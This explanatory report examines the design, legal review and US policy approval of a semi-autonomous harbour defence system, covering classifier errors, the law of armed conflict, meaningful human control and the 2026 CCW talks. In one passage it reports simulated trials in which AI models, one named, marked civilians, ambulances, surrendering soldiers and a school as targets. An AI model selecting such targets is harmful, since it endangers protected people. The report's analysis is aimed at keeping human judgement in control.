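Stein and colleagues recovered a little under half of the loss by using image-generating software to add camouflage to a quarter of the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9. The remedy worked less well for a specialised camouflage that the software did not reproduce convincingly. The average score there fell from 75.4 to 70.9, though results varied between runs. The test set had only 303 camouflaged pictures, and they tried only one type of detector. Their approach also requires someone to foresee which camouflage the enemy will use.

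Detectors not trained on military data did much worse. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 new video frames from France and Norway, with snow, rain and partly hidden objects. The best overall score was about 29, on a more lenient version of the measure than the one Stein and colleagues used. On small objects seen from the air, no detector reached 10 on the stricter version. These objects each covered less than 32 by 32 pixels, and the harbour boat at 5 km is only about 15 pixels long.

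These scores are not the percentage of objects recognised, and some were low only because a detector's box left out a tank's gun barrel. All the aerial video came from France and all the ground video from Norway, so the effects of viewpoint and location are hard to separate. The detectors had an easier task than a harbour classifier, because Liezenga and colleagues merged civilian and military vehicles into one class. They note that a human operator would still have to assess the threat.

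Extra training on civilian drone pictures made the detectors better with views from the air but worse with views from the ground. A similar update to the harbour software might improve its use of the interceptor's camera but introduce new errors on the shore cameras. An operator who had learned which boats the old version confused would have to learn which ones the new version confuses.

Poor image quality can do similar damage. *COD10K-C* (2026), a test built from 2,026 pictures of camouflaged objects, reports that a model's score for outlining the objects may fall from 0.73 to 0.55 under moderate motion blur. The dataset is not military, but a camera on a fast interceptor will also produce blurred pictures. For radar images, the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists clutter, unfamiliar imaging conditions and electronic jamming among the difficulties for recognition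 software.

General-purpose AI models can choose the wrong targets even when the image shows the relevant fact. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports on trials by Vals, an AI evaluation company, in which models from several companies marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. Vals also showed the models satellite images of the Minab school in which a wall separated the school from the military compound next door. According to IBTimes UK, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. These trials were simulations with commercial models, so they are not evidence of how a fielded military system performs. Some requests also asked for exactly three targets, which may have encouraged the models to name doubtful ones.

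The harbour designer can include such losses in the base-rate calculation. Suppose heavy rain reduces the share of hostile boats that the software detects from 95% to 70% and raises the share of harmless boats that it wrongly flags from 2% to 10%. In the open harbour it would then produce 7 true alarms and 99 false ones, and an operator who needs 30 seconds for each would spend 53 minutes on them. In closed waters 97% of alarms would still be right, but the software would miss 12 of the 40 attack boats. An operator who checked only the alarms would have little reason to suspect these misses, so the console should warn of poor visibility and direct the operator to the boats that the software has not flagged.

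## Identifying the decisions that the law of armed conflict assigns to people

So far, this report has treated a mistaken attack on a fishing boat only as a false alarm that the operator failed to reject. Such an attack may also break the law of armed conflict, the rules on how the parties to a war may fight. Those rules require particular judgements before and during an attack. A designer can treat each judgement as a function that somebody must perform with enough information and in the time available.

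The most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so the rules on attacks also apply to a system that only defends a pier. The duties fall on states and people. *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* notes that machines are not subjects of this law, and McFarland thinks there is only a remote possibility that they ever will be.

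### From legal duties to functions

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives (Article 48). Articles 51(2) and 52(1) forbid attacks on civilians and civilian objects, and Article 51(4)(a) forbids attacks not directed at a specific military objective. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, imagine a weapon that can distinguish military from civilian aircraft, but whose user leaves the relevant sensors off where airliners may be flying. That use would be unlawful even though the weapon could be used lawfully. A harbour crew that turned off the cameras to save bandwidth would risk the same violation.

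Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) has a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. Schmitt and Thurnher think doubt bars an attack only when it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. For software to apply that standard, someone has to turn it into a threshold. In the open harbour only 32% of alarms were right, so it is hard to see how a reasonable attacker could act on the alarm alone.

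The proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test concerns expected harm rather than actual harm. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths, but the attack unpredictably causes 15. The attack is still proportionate if five deaths would not have been excessive.

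Software can use a weapon's precision, its blast and the likely presence of civilians to estimate the harm to them. Military advantage is harder to program because it depends on the state of the war. Destroying a tank is worth more when it is firing on friendly troops than when it is far from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a person could set a limit on civilian harm in advance, and that accepting one civilian death to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If destroying a tank does not justify even one civilian death at that stage of the war, the commander should not send a weapon whose limit nobody can adjust.

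Article 57 sets out precautions, including verifying the target, warning civilians where circumstances permit and choosing the means that will harm them least. Most of these duties require only what is feasible, meaning practically possible given humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the duty to choose the least harmful means forbids using an autonomous system if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. They add that an autonomous system may sometimes be the less harmful choice, for instance because its sensors are better.

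| Duty | Article | Question about the function | Answer in the harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Who establishes that this boat is a military objective, and from what evidence? | The operator, from the camera, the track and any reply |
| Doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | How much doubt prevents an attack? | The commander sets the standard and the operator applies it |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Who compares civilian harm with military advantage? | The commander for foreseeable cases, the operator for the boat on the screen |
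| Choice of means | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Would another response do less harm? | The commander when planning, the operator when several responses are available |
| Warning | 57(2)(c) | Who warns, and who listens for a reply? | The operator |
| Cancelling or suspending | 57(2)(b) | Who is watching after launch, and until when can they act? | The operator, with help from limits in the interceptor's controller |

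Under Article 49(3), the Protocol's detailed rules on attacks mainly cover warfare that may harm civilians on land. For operations at sea, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions", and a lawyer advising on the interceptor would also consult the law of naval warfare. It is still safer to design for the fuller list in Article 57, especially because an explosion near the pier could injure people ashore.

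The United States, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and some other states are not parties to the Protocol, but customary law still binds them. Customary law arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Schmitt and Thurnher treat distinction, proportionality and the precautions in Article 57 as custom. They say lawyers generally regard the presumption about persons as custom too, but disagree over whether the presumption about objects is. A designer working for a non-party therefore faces nearly the same questions as one working for a party.

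### Cancelling an attack that has begun

People can make many of these judgements before launch, but Article 57(2)(b) also covers what they learn afterwards. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

Article 57(2)(a) places its duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, while Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must act. It is naturally read as covering anyone who learns of the problem and can stop the attack. In the harbour, that means the operator, and also the commander if the operator has time to call. The software may detect a fishing boat first, but it has no legal duties. Its detection helps only if it alerts a person in time or triggers a stop that a person programmed beforehand.

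Under the rest of Article 57, it is a weak excuse for an attacker to say that nothing could "become apparent" to an operator who wasn't watching. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify the target, which for Schmitt and Thurnher includes using any sensor that would improve identification. They accept that a commander need not send an extra drone if the risk of losing it outweighs what it would add. A commander who could easily keep a camera on the target but chooses not to cannot use that defence.

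The duty to cancel an attack under Article 57(2)(b) has no fixed time limit, but in practice it ends when the attack can no longer be stopped. A bullet can't be stopped once the gunner pulls the trigger, while a weapon with a radio link may be recallable until seconds before impact. The article therefore does not by itself oblige designers to make every weapon recallable. But if a recallable weapon and one that isn't are both available and would do the job, the duty to choose the least harmful means may favour the recallable one.

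Suppose the harbour operator consents to an attack when the uncrewed boat is 3 km from the pier. The interceptor and the boat both travel at 20 metres per second, so they will meet after 75 seconds, 1.5 km out. Forty seconds into the run, a fishing boat with three people aboard comes out from behind an anchored ship, close to the meeting point. The software takes its usual 20 seconds to classify the fishing boat and display it, so the operator sees it at 60 seconds. The interceptor needs 3 seconds to receive a command and turn away, so the operator can cancel no later than 72 seconds into the run. The operator therefore has 12 seconds to make a judgement that takes 30 seconds.

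The cancel button works throughout, but the operator does not have enough time to decide whether to press it. If the software displayed new contacts within 2 seconds, before classifying them, the operator would have the full 30 seconds.

Suspending the attack would gain more time. Suppose the controller stops the interceptor as soon as an unknown contact appears near the meeting point. At 42 seconds the interceptor is 840 metres from the pier and the attack boat is 2,160 metres away. The attack boat needs another 58 seconds to reach the 1 km line where the interceptor must stop it, and the interceptor can get there in 8 seconds. The operator therefore gains about 50 seconds, less any radio delay, and can still defend the pier.

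An operator who notices the fishing boat still has to decide what the law requires. If the interceptor has mistaken it for the target, the operator must cancel the interception. If it is only near the target, the operator has to weigh the likely harm to three people against the harm the attack boat would do if it were not stopped. The answer may depend on whether the pier is empty or has a troopship alongside. Even if the harm from the interception would not be excessive, the operator should reduce it if possible, perhaps by waiting until the fishing boat has passed.

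Fifty seconds is little time to work this out from scratch, so the commander should give guidance before the watch begins. The existing order limits attacks to boats with nobody aboard but doesn't cover bystanders. The commander could add that the interceptor must hold whenever a crewed boat is within 200 metres of the target. Such an order may be stricter than the law. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the same of limits programmed into autonomous weapons, which they compare to rules of engagement.

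### Reviewing the operator's role as well as the hardware

Under Article 36, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine, before using it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Means are weapons and weapon systems, and methods are the tactics and procedures for using them.

Schmitt and Thurnher hold that customary law requires non-parties to review new weapons too, but they find no consensus that it requires non-parties to review new methods. This matters because operator control can be either a feature of the machine or a procedure for using it. McFarland suggests that an autonomous system may raise a question of method when it has more than one mode of operation. A non-party might therefore review the harbour's radar, software and interceptor but see no need to review a later decision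 to run them under an operator's veto.

Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They can't assess that use from the hardware alone, because it also depends on the operator's role. In the open harbour, the same equipment would attack mostly harmless boats if it acted on every alarm, but mostly hostile ones if a reliable operator had to consent to each attack.

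Where a weapon will be used matters just as much. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell civilians from combatants. The same weapon might pass a review if it were meant only for places without civilians and its user could confine it there. They think it arguably needs a time limit as well, since few areas stay free of civilians. The harbour designer should therefore tell reviewers which functions need the operator's consent, how long the operator has to decide on each, in what traffic and weather, and when the operator can last cancel.

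Schmitt and Thurnher argue that any significant modification calls for another review. A change from operator consent to operator veto would be hard to call insignificant, even though it may take only a single setting. A retrained classifier that makes new kinds of error might also qualify, and lawyers would need engineers to explain its reliability figures.

A weapon that passes review can still be used in unlawful attacks, because reviewers generally leave out proportionality and precautions, which depend on the circumstances of each attack. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, want reviewers to consider the Martens Clause too. This clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Schmitt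 and Thurnher reply that treaties now cover weapons so thoroughly that the clause will very rarely make a difference.

### Whether choices before launch are enough

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that machines will not be able to make the subjective judgements the law requires for the foreseeable future. They argue that autonomous weapons can still be lawful because people can make those judgements earlier. A programmer or operator sets the thresholds, and a commander decides whether the weapon will behave lawfully in a particular place. The weapon then only has to measure whether it has reached a threshold, and break off or ask for guidance if it has.

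Their argument depends on how much can change after launch. They write that the longer it has been since a person last set the weapon's parameters, the greater the risk of results that the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it. For example, settings based on harbour traffic on a quiet day would be poorly suited to the traffic during a regatta.

Schmitt and Thurnher were replying to *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argued that such weapons could not judge people's intentions or weigh proportionality, and would lack the compassion that restrains soldiers. Schmitt and Thurnher answered that pilots already attack aircraft far beyond visual range, that emotions also drive people to commit atrocities, and that the law requires people to act reasonably rather than perfectly.

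They also point to human errors. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American F-15 pilots passed close to two US Army helicopters, misidentified them as Iraqi and shot them down. These cases are good evidence that a human decision does not guarantee distinction, but weaker evidence that a machine alone would have done better, because a correct altitude reading doesn't show whether an aircraft is civilian.

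The ICRC is concerned about what a weapon can recognise and what its user can foresee. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Haines doubts that autonomous weapons can recognise the contextual signals that show a soldier is wounded or wants to surrender. Article 41 protects such soldiers from attack. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest.

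The ICRC's and Schmitt and Thurnher's positions are closer than the argument over a ban makes them seem. Both hold that existing law already forbids weapons with effects that the user cannot control. They disagree about whether states need a new treaty and about weapons that target people, which Schmitt and Thurnher would allow in suitable surroundings with suitable thresholds for doubt.

In the harbour, a designer could protect the fishing crew before launch by foreseeing that boats will appear and programming the interceptor to hold. That rule would not help if two fishermen climbed onto the attack boat, thinking it was adrift, and the software could not detect them. An operator with a clear picture might notice them. Schmitt and Thurnher's argument is strongest when someone has foreseen the change and a sensor can detect it, while the ICRC's is strongest when neither is true.

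### Responsibility of the operator, commander and developer

Human Rights Watch also argued that there is no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Schmitt and Thurnher call this a false premise, since a person always decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. An operator who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and uses it where the two mix, commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Commanders are also criminally responsible if they ordered the attack, knew about it and failed to stop it, or learned of it later and failed to hold anyone accountable.

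They see almost no such liability for designers, unless they built the system specifically to commit a war crime. This is hard to reconcile with McFarland's conclusion that control over legally regulated decisions, and responsibility for them, shifts towards those who develop and deploy the system. If both are right about the current situation, developers gain control over decisions for which criminal law will rarely hold them liable. McFarland also suggests that the law of armed conflict may be limited in how far it can appropriately regulate soldiers' changed relationship with their weapons.

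Suppose the developer of the harbour system filters out every contact shorter than 5 metres because most of them are waves. A small fishing boat then never appears on the screen, and its crew die in an interception. The operator couldn't have known about the boat, nobody had told the commander about the filter, and the developer had made an ordinary engineering compromise, so there may be no individual to convict. Under Article 91, the state is still responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations.

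The designer can reduce this problem by telling the commander what the filter removes and letting the commander change it. The commander then makes an informed choice and can answer for it. This works only if the commander has the training to understand the filter and the time to consider it; otherwise the designer has only shifted the blame to the commander.

### Meaningful human control

Many proposals for new rules use the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision, introduced it in a 2013 paper on British policy. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give the example of a person who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A human fires the weapon, but without meaningful control, because that person knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

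Horowitz and Scharre's definition has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

A harbour operator who approves ten boats without examining them fails on the first component. An operator who sees only one pixel where a person might be fails on the second, no matter how much time there is to decide.

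The definition does not require approval of each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count existing missile defences as under meaningful control because people set their rules of engagement, activate them and can turn them off. They reject the stricter standard proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons. That standard included full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that an attack with a sling cannot be aborted once the stone is released.

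Their objection is persuasive against a definition that covers all weapons, but much less so for the harbour, where the interceptor takes 75 seconds to reach its target and already has a radio link.

States disagree over the phrase partly because it has no agreed definition and its legal effect is unclear. Some people treat it as a principle for designing weapons that can comply with existing law. Others treat it as a separate requirement, so a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal. A government developing autonomous weapons has reason to resist the second reading and to worry that a vague phrase might lead to it.

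The alternatives are vague too. The US directive on autonomous weapons refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". A background paper for UN talks, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, has "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its title. The choice between "judgement" and "control" may matter more than the adjective, because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and then leave the weapon alone, whereas "control" more readily suggests that someone can still intervene.

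### The UN talks and the outcome of November 2026

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The group could therefore draft rules without settling whether they would be binding.

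The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The members agreed to this description only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing has consensus until everything has. The harbour system falls outside it while the operator must consent to each launch. If the operator could only veto launches, the system's status would be less clear, because it could complete an attack without intervention even though the operator was able to intervene.

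The group's chair presented further changes in January 2026, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A UN transcript shows that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The parties then had to decide at their November Review Conference what to do next.

Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The chair-designate of the responsible committee, a Peruvian ambassador, suggested 30 days over two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States instead wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument.

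About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years for this work and will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The UN disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

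The mandate sets the diplomats' agenda and places no new duty on anyone who designs or uses a weapon. The rolling text and the definitions of meaningful human control are only proposals. The harbour's designer must comply with customary law, and with the Protocol if the state is a party to it. A new binding protocol in 2028 would apply only to states that accepted it. States that lose patience with consensus could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the Ottawa Convention on landmines, but the United States never ratified that treaty.

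## Meeting national policy and obtaining approval

A designer working for the United States doesn't have to wait for a treaty, because the Pentagon already has its own rules on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers the design, testing, fielding and use of such weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, so some newer documents refer to it that way.)

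The directive is an instruction to the department's own organisations. It adds to the legal duties without replacing any of them, and a weapon that needs senior approval under the directive also needs a legal review.

### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, which means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

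| Class | Definition | Closest arrangement in the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Once activated, it is intended to engage only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Consent |
| Autonomous | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Unsupervised operation or veto |
| Operator-supervised autonomous (part of the class above) | The operator can intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs | Veto |

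A weapon under an operator's veto is therefore autonomous, a point that the draft text from the UN talks leaves less clear.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank them, choose when to fire and steer the munition, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The harbour system is semi-autonomous while the operator consents to each launch.

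The operator may also select several targets together if they form a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla. Approving an attack on five boats approaching side by side would probably qualify, but approving an attack on everything faster than 20 knots for the next hour would not, because that is a general class of target. The software would then be selecting the boats, and the weapon would be autonomous even though a person had approved the attack.

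A weapon with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous. By that rule, the Super aEgis II sentry gun would be autonomous even if a customer used only its consent mode.

The directive is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that run without supervision, but it does not cover some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

### Judgement, limits and displays

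The directive requires that commanders and operators of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

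People can exercise this judgement before launch. Senior reviewers consider how commanders and operators will plan and use the weapon, so a commander's choice of closed waters and a two-hour period could count towards the standard. The harbour designer should define the judgement in measurable terms, because a tester cannot measure "appropriate". For example, the operator might have to decide whether anyone is aboard each boat, with at least 30 seconds to do so and a picture in which a person is three pixels wide.

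The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose the commander limits each interception to 120 seconds and to water within 3 km of the pier. The operator consents when the attack boat is 3 km out, and the interceptor leaves the pier at 20 metres per second, the same speed as the boat. After 40 seconds the boat turns back to sea, and because the speeds are equal, the gap stays at 1,400 metres. At 120 seconds the interceptor is 2.4 km from the pier, inside the permitted area but out of time, so its controller has to break off or request permission to continue.

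The rule requires the operator's input before the weapon goes beyond its limits, so a controller that sent the operator a message and continued unless stopped would break it. Even a weapon that normally acts unless the operator vetoes it therefore needs consent to exceed those limits. If the radio link is down, its only option is to break off.

The directive also sets three requirements for the interface, so that operators can make informed decisions about targets:

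- Trained operators must readily understand it, for example because it shows which actions they need to take and which the system will take. The harbour console should state whether the interceptor will wait or launch if the operator does nothing.
- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status, such as which boat the interceptor is chasing.
- It must provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The operator should be able to stand down the interceptor without also losing the radar.

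None of these sets a minimum decision time, so a console could meet all three and still show ten boats to an operator who has time to judge only six.

### Approval before development and before fielding

Autonomous weapons need two rounds of senior approval unless an exemption applies. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both rounds, joined each time by a different under secretary.

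| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgement | The design includes what people need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that equipment, training and procedures allow it |
| Failures and bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Safety measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
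| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Formal development begins at a set milestone for the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. The first approval therefore comes while the designer can still change how control is divided between operator and machine at modest cost. Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, so a unit that uses a weapon operationally needs the second approval even if it calls the weapon experimental.

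A working group from the offices involved supports the reviewers and can advise a programme whether it needs their approval. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in urgent military need, at the request of any of the four officials.

The directive exempts four classes from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people) to defend staffed installations, or vehicles and vessels with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks.
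- Operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel targets.

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary acquisition process. The programme must also document why the exemption applies, ideally before formal development and again before fielding. But senior officials do not specifically check the risks to non-targets, which matters in places such as a harbour full of fishing boats.

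An approved weapon must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. A weapon that was never reviewed also needs senior review if it is modified to act autonomously, unless it is exempt. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for a purpose outside its exemption.

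The word "substantially" is open to interpretation. Retraining the harbour classifier on local ferries might stay within an earlier approval, though engineers would still have to test that the update had not degraded any critical safety feature. Retraining it to recognise crewed patrol boats as targets would almost certainly fall outside that approval.

### The harbour system under the directive

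Suppose the pier belongs to an American naval base. The radar, cameras, classification software and interceptor are identical in every row below.

| Use | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator selects each boat, in the harbour or at sea | Semi-autonomous | No, if there is no autonomous mode |
| The software selects uncrewed boats attacking the staffed base, and the operator can veto | Operator-supervised | Probably not, as local defence |
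| The same, but the operator cannot intervene | Autonomous | Yes |
| The interceptor searches for boats at sea and the operator can veto | Operator-supervised | Yes, because this is not local defence |
| The interceptor protects a deployed uncrewed supply vessel from uncrewed boats, and the operator can veto | Operator-supervised | No |
| The software selects divers approaching the pier, and the operator can veto | Operator-supervised | Yes, because the targets are people |

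A system's row depends on its supervision, target and use. Doubling the classifier's accuracy or replacing it with a crude speed test would not change the row. In this respect the directive treats control as separate from complexity, much as Scharre and Horowitz do. Complexity still matters during testing, where software that uses AI must meet extra requirements, and when engineers change an algorithm after approval.

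The second row is marked "probably" because the designer has to establish several facts. One is that the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack, and the directive gives no figures for either. Ten boats attacking at once could reasonably be called a saturation attack, but a single boat on a quiet night does not clearly meet either condition. The designer could document the minimum number of boats for the exemption and lock the veto mode when there are fewer.

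Another is that the operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. In the earlier example of a fishing boat that appeared near the meeting point, the cancel button worked throughout, but the operator had only 12 seconds to make a judgement that needed 30. A reviewer could reasonably doubt that this counts as supervision.

The targets must also be materiel. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, and the commander intends to attack only boats with nobody aboard. The system could therefore qualify because of the commander's order, even though the radar can't show whether a boat is empty and, at 5 km, the camera can't either.

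The interceptor need not be based at the pier, since the exemption includes networked defence from elsewhere. But an automated fuel jetty with nobody on it would not count as an installation with personnel.

The test's main weakness, in the first row, is that a designer can avoid senior review by keeping the operator's consent, whatever its quality. An operator who approves a coloured label after five seconds has still selected the target under the directive, so no senior official reviews the arrangement. If the operator instead had a veto, good pictures and a full minute to decide, the same system would need two approvals to patrol at sea. Both arrangements must still meet the directive's standard of human judgement.

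### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon had apparently published no replacement by early December, although it may have issued one without publicity. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, and a designer should ask the department whether it is still in force before relying on it.

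The memorandum gives only general directions for the update. It calls for faster adoption of AI, the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system that acts unless the operator vetoes it would meet that definition, as would one that waits for the operator's consent, so the definition gives little indication of how much operator control the new directive will require.

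Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then restrict American bases or overflights. An adversary would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

Others worried less about the policy being revised. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds said that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months. Horowitz, by then out of government, trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons but thought Congress should require by law that humans make decisions about force. A Senate defence bill would have required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks with AI, but explained the phrase no further than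 the directive does.

Critics also disagree about what an update should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets to commanders can fall outside it. Including such software would bring the harbour's filtering and ranking under scrutiny even if the interceptor belonged to a different programme. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions and sees a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

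### Human monitoring in the new targeting doctrine

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The document is unclassified but not public. According to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, it describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight.

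Asked about the report, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes the future. The two are hard to reconcile as a lasting policy, because a human who only monitors an action can at most veto it.

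Another official told NOTUS that, according to Directive 3000.09, an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive doesn't use that phrase, and it sets out how to approve weapons that engage targets without further human intervention. A harbour designer should follow the directive's definitions rather than either statement. If a requirement calls for "human monitoring", the designer should ask its author whether the monitor can stop the interceptor and how long the monitor has to do so.

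### Faster reviews for weapons against drones

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. Officials may grant interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk, so operators can use a system while others complete the paperwork. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify the secretary's office.

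The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's release as published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, adds that the memo does not change the rules on operational use or authorise any violation of the law.

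The memo concerns uncrewed aircraft, so it would not speed up approval of the harbour interceptor, but it would apply to an anti-drone gun on the same pier. If another base had already cleared that gun for use over empty fields, the designer would need to present the harbour setting as a material change, because missed shots there could land on a ferry. Otherwise the earlier safety review might be accepted without anyone reviewing the gun's use at the harbour.

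Ten days may be enough for the legal review if the programme supplies good evidence about how operators will use the weapon. Much depends on what information the lawyers accept as necessary, because the ten days start when they receive it. If they have only a description of the hardware, they cannot assess whether the operator has time to recognise a civilian aircraft.

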